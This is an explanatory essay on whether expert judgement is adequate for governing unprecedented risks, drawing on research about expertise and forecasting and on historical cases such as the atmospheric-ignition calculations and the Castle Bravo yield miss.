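# Whether expert judgement is adequate for governing unprecedented technological risk

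## The question and the argument behind it

Expert judgement is the use of specialists' opinions to answer questions that measurement has not yet settled, such as how likely a reactor is to leak, whether a modified virus could spread, or how large an explosion will be. Governments and companies rely heavily on it because somebody usually has to decide before the data are complete. The practice is harder to defend when a technology gives people powers that nobody has handled before, as nuclear weapons did in 1945 and as engineered organisms or AI systems more capable than people might. In such cases it is not obvious that anyone has mastered the relevant subject, even if the available specialists know a lot about a related one.

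An airline pilot has landed the same type of aircraft hundreds of times, finds out within seconds whether a landing went well, and belongs to an industry that has studied its own crashes for decades. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, a talk on the dangers of powerful technologies, says that airline deaths per passenger fell by a factor of roughly 50 over 50 years. The physicists behind the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 were at least as accomplished in their own field, but their early hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons when they expected 6. Unlike the pilot, they had no long record of success at the task itself, and relied on their success at related tasks, very few earlier explosions of the kind, and a theory that turned out to be incomplete.

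### Two meanings of "expert"

An *expert by standing* is someone whom others recognise as an expert because of credentials, position or the esteem of peers. An *expert by performance* is someone whose judgements in a domain others have checked against outcomes and found better than most. One person can be both, and in everyday speech people assume that the two go together, but not all researchers do. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count superior, reproducible performance among the marks of expertise, but note that some approaches leave it out and rely on nominations by peers.

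The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) point out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that few occupations score performance the way rated chess does, which is a practical reason for relying on peers. Firefighters, for example, notice when a fire would have spread less under a different captain, and their opinion of that captain is worth something because they have watched the fires. Peer esteem should track performance where colleagues can see it, but it becomes less reliable where they can't.

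*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) compared experts' standing with their accuracy among 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. At six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, participants rated how well they and everyone else in the room would do on a set of test questions, then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85 overall, and the correlation was strong even in workshops where people had only a one-minute introduction to go on. Ratings also rose with years of experience, but they did not predict accuracy to a statistically significant degree in any of the six workshops.

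This evidence is limited because each group had only 13 to 25 members, so only a strong relationship would have shown up reliably. In the final round, the correlation slightly favoured the higher-rated people in five of the six workshops. Everyone who took part also had relevant training, so the results can't be used to compare specialists with the public. But they do show that professionals can agree confidently on who the best judge is with little evidence for it. Burgman reports a similar pattern from a forecasting experiment with the US intelligence service. According to Pursuit's *When experts get it spectacularly wrong*, he said all five research groups involved had found that experience, publications and status were no guide to a person's ability to predict or judge an unknown fact.

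An expert's standing still matters to governance, for a reason unrelated to accuracy. *Pseudoexpertise*, a philosophical analysis of the concept, points out that experts can serve an audience of non-experts only if the audience recognises them as experts. A ministry cannot consult someone with excellent judgement if it has never heard of them. In practice, then, "leave it to the experts" means relying on people who are recognised as experts and hoping that enough of them also perform well.

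### What makes a risk unprecedented

An *unprecedented risk* is a possible harm from a new capability, with no record of similar cases and perhaps no chance to learn from a first failure. Three questions help identify such risks. Is there a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate? Would trials reveal the danger before the decision is made? If something goes wrong, will there be a second attempt?

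| | Reference class | Feedback before the decision | Second attempt after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new drug | Yes: many earlier drugs | Yes: animal studies, then trials on people | Yes: regulators can withdraw it, though too late for some patients |
| The first atomic test, July 1945 | None for nuclear explosions | Partial: laboratory measurements, but no explosion | Yes after a dud; no if the explosion had ignited the atmosphere |
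| Superhuman AI | In dispute | Partial: experiments on weaker systems | Yes after a contained failure; no after a permanent loss of control |

The drug is the ordinary case, and regulators have built their whole procedure around it. The atomic test is a mixed case. If the bomb had failed to work, physicists could have tried again, but they also took seriously the possibility that the explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the air, and nobody could have tried again after that. The last criterion therefore applies to harms rather than technologies, because the same device can carry one danger that its makers would survive and learn from and another that they would not.

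Superhuman AI is the hardest of the three to classify. Nielsen uses "artificial superintelligence" to mean a system that can rapidly learn to do far better than an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks. Developers can get real feedback by studying the weaker systems that precede it, but they cannot fully check beforehand whether the lessons still hold for a system that outperforms the people testing it.

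The reference-class test rests on a distinction from economics. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, described three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is calculation, which works for a perfect die. The second is counting how often something happens, as with building fires. Nobody can say whether a particular building will burn, but an insurer who covers enough buildings can turn the losses into a fixed cost. The third is estimation, which a manufacturer uses when deciding whether to enlarge his factory. His situation is too unlike others for calculation or counting, so he forms an estimate and then estimates how far to trust it. Knight called the measurable cases "risk" and the unmeasurable ones "uncertainty", so most unprecedented risks are uncertainties in his terms.

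The difference is easy to miss because estimates and measured probabilities take the same form. When a specialist puts the chance of a disaster at 5%, the figure looks like an insurer's, but no tally of disasters supports it. Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that a judgement is correct. He was arguing in part against the economist Irving Fisher, who held that probability is always an estimate. On Fisher's view, the insurer and the specialist differ only in how much evidence they have.

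Knight himself qualified the distinction in two ways. He conceded that nothing is absolutely unique, and that anyone can form a class of similar cases by defining similarity loosely enough. Much of the dispute over whether superhuman AI has a reference class is about how loose that definition can be. He also allowed that uniqueness does no harm where the odds are truly calculable. A gambler who knows the odds doesn't need to play the same game twice, since his gains and losses will even out over different games. Knight made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake, because there may be no later games. The same exception applies, on the largest scale, to a danger that threatens everyone's life.

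Knight's most useful concession is that a person's past decisions may form a class even where the cases being judged do not, so we can ask how often that person has been right. This is the idea of an expert by performance, and it gives us some way to assess events that have never happened. But Knight added that we rate a person's judgement within a "more or less defined field of prediction", and an unprecedented technology may well lie outside any field in which someone has earned a good record.

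### What governing involves, and what "adequate" means

Governing a dangerous technology involves at least three jobs. Someone has to estimate the danger. Someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable, in return for what, and for whom. And someone has to act while action can still change the outcome.

Skill at estimating a risk does not give someone authority over whether it is acceptable. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what one change he would make if he could make any. He answered that rear-facing passenger seats would be very slightly safer, but that airlines won't install them because passengers hate them. He is the person to ask about the size of the safety gain, but passengers have at least as good a claim to be heard on whether it is worth the annoyance. No later event will prove either side right, so nobody can be an expert by performance in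 acceptability, at least in the sense of someone whose answers others have checked against outcomes.

Acting in time is a separate difficulty, because even a correct estimate of a risk may change nothing. Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFC refrigerants all had early critics, but Nielsen argues that these critics had little influence because the benefits looked so large and the harms were so easy to contest. He also observes that defence against a new threat often needs a coordinated response from a whole society, and such responses can be only as fast as the institutions involved.

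"Adequate" is also ambiguous. It can mean good enough that a society could reasonably accept the remaining chance of error, or it can mean better than the available alternatives. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar split within psychology. Researchers who admire experts tend to compare professionals with the best practitioners in the field, while sceptics compare them with the best possible use of the same information. An experienced clinician can therefore beat every novice and still lose to a simple formula. Whether specialists are the best judges available bears on who should make decisions about a technology, but it doesn't settle whether to go ahead with the technology at all, because even the best available judgement may not be good enough.

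### The argument in steps

The case against relying on experts runs as follows.

1. Reliable expert judgement needs either repeated experience with feedback or a well-tested theory.
2. An unprecedented technology supplies neither.
3. No established field's mastery transfers to it.
4. Institutions do not make up the shortfall.

Therefore expert judgement alone is inadequate for governing an unprecedented technology.

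The part of premise (1) about experience is well supported. Kahneman and Klein argue that an intuition can be trusted only when the environment is regular and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. They were writing about intuition, however, and the premise's clause about theory covers cases like an engineer who vouches for a bridge longer than any yet built without having seen such bridges fail.

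Premise (2) is the most vulnerable to the facts of a particular case. The physicists of 1945 had much tested nuclear theory, and AI developers can experiment on their weaker systems. Anyone who defends the premise has to show for each technology that theory and experience don't extend to the point where the danger lies, not just claim that the future is unlike the past.

Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, is a famous illustration of premise (3), the claim about transfer. He dismissed the atomic bomb with the words "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that Leahy was not stupid, since he had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis and knew the navy's weapons well. He went wrong by applying that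 knowledge to a device that worked on a different principle. Kahneman and Klein consider such patchiness normal and call it "fractionated expertise". Their examples include auditors who are good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud.

Yet the same episode counts against the unqualified premise. The physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein had gone to President Roosevelt with detailed claims about which materials would undergo fission and why, and they were right. Their expertise did carry over to the bomb. But an official who had to choose between the admiral and the physicists had no way to tell in advance whose field it was, and that weaker claim may be all the argument needs.

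Aviation is the standard counterexample to premise (4). After the fatal accidents of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, the manufacturer strengthened the cabin against metal fatigue. The industry learned from the crashes, so no single engineer needed the foresight to get the design right the first time. But the crashes were visible, followed quickly from the fault, and did not destroy the industry. Nielsen argues that the market supplies safety well under those conditions and badly where harms are slow to appear or fall on third parties. Whether institutions can improve judgement without accidents to learn from is an open question, and premise (4) depends on the answer.

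The conclusion is narrower than it first appears, because it concerns whether expert judgement alone is adequate in absolute terms. Experts could still serve as advisers or as one check among several. The argument rests mainly on doubts about estimating danger. It extends to governance as a whole only because nobody who badly misjudges the size of a danger can set a sensible limit on it or act on it at the right moment.

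To conclude that someone else should decide, as critics of expertise often do, requires a fifth, comparative premise: (5) some other person or body would judge better, or would do less damage when mistaken. Premise (2) does not support (5), because everyone lacks the relevant experience and theory. Citizens have no more experience of switching on superintelligent systems than computer scientists do. Someone who accepts (1) to (4) but rejects (5) could reasonably conclude that experts should keep the decision and make it far more cautiously, or that the technology should be delayed.

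Three alternatives to expert judgement recur. The lay alternative is to let ordinary citizens make or share the decision, on the grounds that they will live with the danger and have no career invested in the technology. The heroic alternative is to rely on an individual to act alone at the critical moment, as the Soviet officers Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov did when, according to Nielsen, each stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange. The rebellious alternative is to rely on people who refuse, resign or protest, such as Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Nazi Germany had stopped pursuing its own bomb.

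## How experts acquire skill, and what it depends on

Much of what psychologists know about skilled judgement comes from studying people who have to decide quickly. In the 1980s Gary Klein and two colleagues studied commanders of firefighting companies, who can't stop to list their options while a building burns. The researchers expected each commander to narrow the options to two and compare them. Usually the commanders thought of only one, which was all they needed.

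Klein's explanation is the *recognition-primed decision* model. A commander notices cues about the fire and the building that match a pattern he has built up over more than ten years of real and imagined fires, and the match brings a plausible action to mind. He imagines carrying it out and, if he sees no problem, gives the order. If he sees a problem, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't fix it, he tries the next most plausible action in the same way. Kahneman and Klein report that commanders could anticipate how flames would spread through a building and notice signs that a house was likely to collapse.

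People with this kind of skill often can't say which cues they use. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could identify babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers took them through particular cases, the nurses identified a range of cues, some new to the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had worked only with adults might have misread them.

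The commander corrects his plan before acting, by imagining the result, and corrects his stored patterns afterwards, when he sees what the fire did. If he never learns the outcome, his patterns don't change, however often he uses them.

### Chess and the value of familiar patterns

Chess lets researchers study stored patterns under controlled conditions, because ratings measure each player's skill. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters start with better moves than weaker players but do not consider more of them. He also showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly.

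In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one look, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the same numbers of pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

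The master therefore did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw the board in "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that he could remember as single items. If short-term memory holds about five items and each is a group of four or five pieces, a master can hold 20 or more pieces in mind. They estimated that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 chunks, which take about a decade of serious play to learn.

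Three players is a tiny sample, but later work supports the main result. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. The players recalled larger chunks, and the size of a player's largest chunk rose with skill.

Later evidence suggests that expertise gives some help even on random boards, contrary to the earlier claim. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled studies from chess, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts recalled scrambled material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. Sala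 and Gobet attribute this to a few small familiar patterns that remain by chance after scrambling. A new technology may resemble a partly scrambled board, since some of the physics or biology will be familiar, and specialists should then keep some of their advantage.

### What the environment has to supply

Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman began with opposite attitudes to experts, since Klein had spent years documenting good intuition and Kahneman bad intuition. Their joint article, a review rather than a new experiment, explains their two conditions for skilled intuition, a regular environment and a chance to learn it. A regular environment has valid cues, which are stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next. Learning those cues takes long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

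A stock trader lacks valid cues. If public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so more years of trading don't help. By contrast, a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding will burn according to regular physical laws, but a firefighter has had no opportunity to learn how such a building burns. Specialists in unprecedented technologies are often in the firefighter's position. The danger may follow regular laws that they could in principle learn, but somebody may have to decide before they have the chance.

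An environment can be regular enough to learn from even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but still benefits from skill, because better bets make more money over time. A specialist's estimate that a new device has a 10% chance of failing can likewise be based on knowledge.

Specialists can't always tell whether they have this kind of skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. He called this the *illusion of validity*. His experience also shows that feedback alone is not enough, because people can receive it and remain as confident as before.

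Kahneman and Klein say that real experts can recognise when a case fits no familiar category, an ability that matters for new dangers. They also observe that engineers and weather forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their competence. Both professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Someone who has never worked under those conditions is less likely to know when to refuse.

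*Competence in experts*, a review by the psychologist James Shanteau (1992), suggests which professions meet the conditions. Shanteau argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had looked at fields such as physics.

| Experienced professionals did well | Experienced professionals did poorly | Mixed results |
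|---|---|---|
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, insurance analysts, grain inspectors, livestock judges, soil judges, photo interpreters | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

The successful professions tend to judge things rather than people's behaviour. Their tasks repeat, their subject matter is stable, and they find out whether they were right. These features usually occur together, so the lists can't show how much each one contributes. But they suggest that one technology can raise questions of both kinds. Physicists, in the table's first column, judge whether a nuclear weapon will explode, while intelligence analysts, in the second, judge whether a hostile government will use it.

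People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* if it gives accurate and reliable feedback and *wicked* if the feedback is absent or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) repeats his example of a kind environment, that of a meteorologist with good current data and a sound knowledge of how weather systems develop. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of a wicked one, in which an early 20th-century doctor believed he could spot patients who were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue but did not wash his hands, so he gave typhoid to the people he had picked out and grew more confident with each new case.

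People can sometimes make an environment kinder. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, the software engineer Marc Brooker (2019) applies that lesson to his own trade, writing, "We must build kind systems." A laboratory can likewise run small trials and record minor faults so that its staff can learn from them. This is much harder when the harm appears only at full scale.

### When skill gets in the way

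The patterns that help an expert find a good answer quickly can also keep the expert from noticing a better one. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung* effect, after a German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. He gave people several puzzles that could all be solved by one method, and later a puzzle that could be solved only by a simpler method. Of those who had practised the old method, 64% failed the later puzzle, compared with 5% of a group that had not practised it.

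Luchins's participants had learned the method only minutes earlier, so they were not experts. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, tried a similar test on strong chess players. They set up a position in which White could win in five moves by a famous sequence called smothered mate, or in three moves by a less familiar route, and asked for the shortest win. Everyone saw the smothered mate first. All the grandmasters and half of the international masters then found the shorter win, but only 18% of masters and none of the candidate masters did.

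The researchers then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Every player who had missed the three-move win now found it, so they had not lacked the knowledge. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the altered position to weaker players, and estimated that seeing the familiar solution had reduced the experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations below them, a gap so wide that the weaker player would almost never win a game. Twelve other experts who looked at both solutions did not anticipate this effect, predicting on average that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

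Eye-tracking helped to explain the failure. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a follow-up in which candidate masters said they were searching for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. They were presumably sincere, so even a specialist's honest assurance that she has considered the alternatives may be weak evidence of how well she considered them.

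The strongest chess players were the least affected, and average players could not find the three-move win even without the distraction, so the results do not show that beginners do better than experts. The groups were also small (the 18% of masters was two people), and the familiar answer was itself a good way to win. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts avoided it. Experts are most likely to miss a better approach when the established one works well enough that nothing prompts them to keep looking.

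Experts also have trouble when the rules of a task change. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had people play bridge against a computer under altered rules. Experts still outperformed novices, but deep changes to the game's structure disrupted experts more than novices. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, a review of research on inflexible experts, reports that new tax rules similarly interfered with experienced practitioners' reasoning, while introductory students learned the rules quickly and improved.

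Bilalić and colleagues object that bridge with new rules is a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. This seems fair as a point about the psychology of expertise, but it makes the problem for governments worse. A new technology may also differ so much from earlier ones that experts in those are not experts in it, and governments will still tend to consult them.

### Expert forecasts of politics

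Political experts often don't discover their mistakes as soon as chess players do. The best-known test of their accuracy is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Between the mid-1980s and 2003, he collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's growth rate staying the same, rising or falling, and the expert divided 100% among them. Together, the experts made about 28,000 forecasts, which contained some 82,000 separate probabilities.

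Tetlock scored the forecasts by the squared gap between each probability and what happened. A forecast of 80% received a penalty of 0.04 (0.2 squared) if the event occurred and 0.64 if it did not. He then separated two skills. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster who always quotes the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one case from another.

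On average, the experts did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Events they had called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time. On questions within their own specialism, experts did roughly as well as colleagues from other fields. Tetlock also compared the experts with crude statistical rules, such as predicting that the recent rate of change would continue, and found no area in which the experts clearly beat the rules.

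Some experts did less badly than others. Tetlock used a questionnaire about thinking style to place them on a scale between two types borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain events through one big idea and confidently extend it to new cases. "Foxes" draw on many ideas, distrust grand theories and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialism, where they knew enough to build an elaborate case for a wrong prediction. More famous experts also tended to be less accurate, which matters for how institutions choose experts. According to Bilalić and colleagues, Tetlock also found that when events contradicted experts' theories, they tended to discount the evidence and keep the theories. This leaves little room for learning from feedback.

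Tetlock's book suggests that some knowledge improves political forecasts, but that extra specialist knowledge soon stops helping. The people who matched the specialists were mostly other highly educated professionals working outside their fields, whom Tetlock likened to attentive newspaper readers. Undergraduates who worked from short briefings did much worse. People who cite the book as proof that experts are useless therefore go well beyond its results. Even Kahneman and Klein write that Tetlock's experts were no better than "untrained readers of newspapers", which leaves out how educated most of those people were.

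The study also tested only one of the things experts do, which is forecasting. Tetlock did not ask his participants to design a reactor, diagnose a fault or explain how a treaty works, and he did not study physicists or biologists forecasting the behaviour of physical systems. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-range political forecasting is impossible. The results fit that view for distant events, but the foxes' advantage means that better thinking could help to answer at least some of the questions.

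Simple rules succeed outside politics too. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, in which mechanical formulas beat human judges in 63, tied in 65 and lost in eight. They say a formula needs, among other things, a body of similar cases and conditions that won't soon change. An unprecedented technology may offer neither. A rule that predicts the future will resemble the recent past will do well in most years, because most years resemble the ones before them, but in 1944 it would not have predicted the atomic bomb.

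### How little a clean record proves

Specialists who manage a rare danger may go through a whole career without a disaster and take this as evidence that their methods work. Simple arithmetic shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose that the chance of a disaster in each trial is *p*, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

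(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives a 95% upper bound of *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20.

There has been no nuclear war in the roughly 80 years since the bombing of Nagasaki. If each year is treated as an independent trial, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/80, or roughly 4%, on the annual probability of one. Any lower probability is still consistent with the record, and the probabilities in that range have very different consequences.

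| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Almost certain |

The record of the past 80 years is compatible with an annual risk of either 0.1% or 1%, and is only about twice as likely under the lower figure. Lowering the upper bound on the risk to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without the event. Airlines can collect such evidence far more quickly. Three million flights without a fatal crash would put the upper bound at one in a million per flight, and the world's airlines make that many flights in about a month. After 30 years without an escape, the head of a dangerous laboratory can rule out only an annual chance above about 10%.

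Even the 4% figure depends on assumptions that don't quite hold. The formula treats every year as equally dangerous, but the risk was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 than in most other years, so the bound applies at best to the average year. The years are also not fully independent, because the same arsenals and alliances carry over from one to the next. In the extreme case, where a single lasting condition settled the outcome for the whole period, 80 quiet years would count as only one trial, which would rule out only probabilities above 95%.

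The historical record is also biased because only survivors can examine it. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone looking back would see a history without one, whether the danger had been large or small. Survivors should therefore be wary of treating their history as a random sample of possible histories. People disagree about how much to discount it, because survival is arguably also some evidence that the danger was low. The bias is weaker for wars that would leave many survivors, and it hardly affects the record of laboratory accidents, since people elsewhere would remain to record them.

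### What theory can add

The main reply to this is that expertise includes theory as well as experience, and many technical questions don't require intuition. Commoncog, a blog about expertise, observes that reasoning from first principles usually works best in engineering. Shanteau's list of successful experts includes physicists and astronomers, even though they regularly make predictions about things nobody has observed.

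An expert who relies on a well-tested theory benefits from the feedback of everyone who has tested it. She can work out how much fuel a new rocket needs without having seen many rockets fail, because other people have already checked the laws of motion in many other settings. The claim that reliable judgement always needs repeated personal experience is therefore too strong. The evidence supports it well for quick, intuitive judgements, but the reliability of a calculation depends on whether the theory still holds in the new case.

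It can be very hard to know whether a method that worked in one case will work in another. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of a planet that nobody had identified. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position. He later applied the same reasoning to irregularities in Mercury's orbit and predicted another planet, Vulcan, even closer to the Sun. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein explained in 1915 that the irregularities came from a slight error in Newton's theory that is noticeable near the Sun.

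Le Verrier had more reason to trust himself when he predicted Vulcan than when he predicted Neptune, because the Neptune prediction had been a famous success. But he could not learn from that success whether Newton's theory was accurate enough for Mercury. Astronomers could search for Vulcan with telescopes, and being wrong did little harm. With a dangerous technology, people may first learn that a theory no longer applies from a disaster that the theory was supposed to rule out.

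## When experts must calculate what nobody has seen

Physicists who feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air had to settle the question by calculation before anyone set off a bomb, whereas astronomers could look for the supposed planet Vulcan with a telescope. Nuclear weapons are a good test of whether theory can replace experience, because very able people had to judge them in advance and later events showed who was right.

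### Igniting the atmosphere

Air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei normally stay apart because their electric charges repel each other, but a nuclear bomb might heat the air enough to push some of them together, making them react and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to start more reactions, the burning could spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk.

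Early calculations satisfied the physicists before the first test in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946. They argued that if a patch of hot air loses energy faster than its nuclear reactions supply it, the patch cools and the burning dies out.

The reaction that worried the three physicists most was two nitrogen nuclei combining and throwing out a helium nucleus, which releases about 17.7 million electronvolts. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists assumed that they react every time they touch. This gave each nucleus a target area, or *cross-section*, of two barns (the barn is a unit for such areas). Experiments that fired neutrons at nitrogen had found cross-sections of no more than about an eighth of a barn. The physicists also assumed that all the energy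 stayed where the reactions released it. Both assumptions made the danger look greater than it probably was.

The main energy loss was radiation. Electrons in very hot air radiate energy when they pass close to nuclei, and air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without warming the air nearby.

On these assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. But the ratio of losses to gains, which the physicists called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts (more than 100 billion degrees). They argued that no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. By their figures, that would require completely consuming more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material. In such a large volume of hot air, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off more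 energy.

Konopinski and his colleagues acknowledged a remote possibility that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way. They warned that even if a reaction stopped after a few hundred metres, it might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They called for further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

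Their conclusion has held up. *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, a later physics paper, derives the conditions under which a nuclear detonation could travel indefinitely through an atmosphere, and shows that the Earth's air and oceans do not meet them. Governments have also exploded hundreds of nuclear weapons in the atmosphere without igniting it.

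The calculation could succeed despite poor data because the physicists only had to show that losses were greater than gains, not predict exactly what would happen. They could therefore shift every doubtful number in the dangerous direction and check whether losses were still greater. This protected the conclusion against moderate errors about the processes they knew, but not against their missing a whole process.

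### Castle Bravo

The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had the harder task of predicting how large the explosion would be. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives their prediction as 6 to 7 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 megatons on 1 March 1954, and its fallout covered 7,000 square miles.

The usual explanation, given by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference site, concerns the lithium in the fuel. Lithium comes in two stable forms, lithium-6 and the slightly heavier lithium-7. A neutron can split lithium-6 into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that makes excellent fusion fuel. The designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert, although it made up most of the lithium in the bomb. But a sufficiently fast neutron can split lithium-7 too:

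neutron + lithium-6 → helium-4 + tritium

fast neutron + lithium-7 → helium-4 + tritium + slower neutron

When tritium fuses with deuterium, another heavy form of hydrogen, it releases neutrons fast enough to drive the lithium-7 reaction. That reaction leaves a slower neutron, which can split a lithium-6 nucleus and make more tritium. On this account, the supposedly inert lithium-7 became extra fuel.

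*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) explains why physicists knew so little about how neutrons produce tritium from lithium-7. Below about 3 million electronvolts, neutrons produce tritium only from lithium-6. Fusion neutrons have about 14 million electronvolts, but few sources of such neutrons were available for experiments until the early 1950s. The first paper to report tritium from lithium-7 by this route appeared on the day of the explosion. Its estimate of the cross-section was about a seventh of the modern value, although it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen.

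Bates and Chadwick say, however, that physicists should have expected the reaction from what they already knew about how lithium-7 nuclei break up. By July 1954, Los Alamos had an estimate close to the modern one, based mostly on existing measurements. Physicists could have done much of that analysis before the test, but they had no strong reason to look for the reaction.

Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos themselves, call this explanation false. If it were true, this would be a textbook case of a missing mechanism. Calculations with the laboratory's modern computer codes show that lithium-7 did not add very much to the yield. At their request for an independent check, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory got similar results with Livermore's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculation, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave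 under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

Their article does not give the new calculations, so outsiders have to take the result largely on trust, though the agreement between two laboratories is some evidence for it. If they are right, weapons scientists spent decades repeating a wrong explanation of their own most famous mistake. The designers learned at once that their prediction had failed, but not which part of it was wrong.

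The yield was also less of a surprise than is often claimed. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, report that the test's scientific staff had asked the designers for a maximum as well as a best estimate. The designers calculated that the yield could reach about 15 megatons and sent the figure on 18 February. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific task group, kept aircraft far enough away to be safe from an even larger explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have saved lives.

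About 665 islanders downwind of the Bravo test received excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached them even at the expected yield, because the size of the cloud does not depend strongly on the yield. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud not much smaller than Bravo's. Both men worked for institutions with a stake in how people remember the test. But if they are right, a perfect prediction of the yield would not have protected the islanders, because the planners also had to predict where the fallout would go.

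### Wrong fields, missing mechanisms and wrong numbers

Unlike Bravo's designers, Admiral Leahy was working outside his own field. He was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off, and Nielsen writes in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that he told Truman the effort was "the biggest fool thing we have ever done." Leahy's expertise was in chemical explosives, so it would have helped to ask a nuclear physicist, but not a better explosives specialist.

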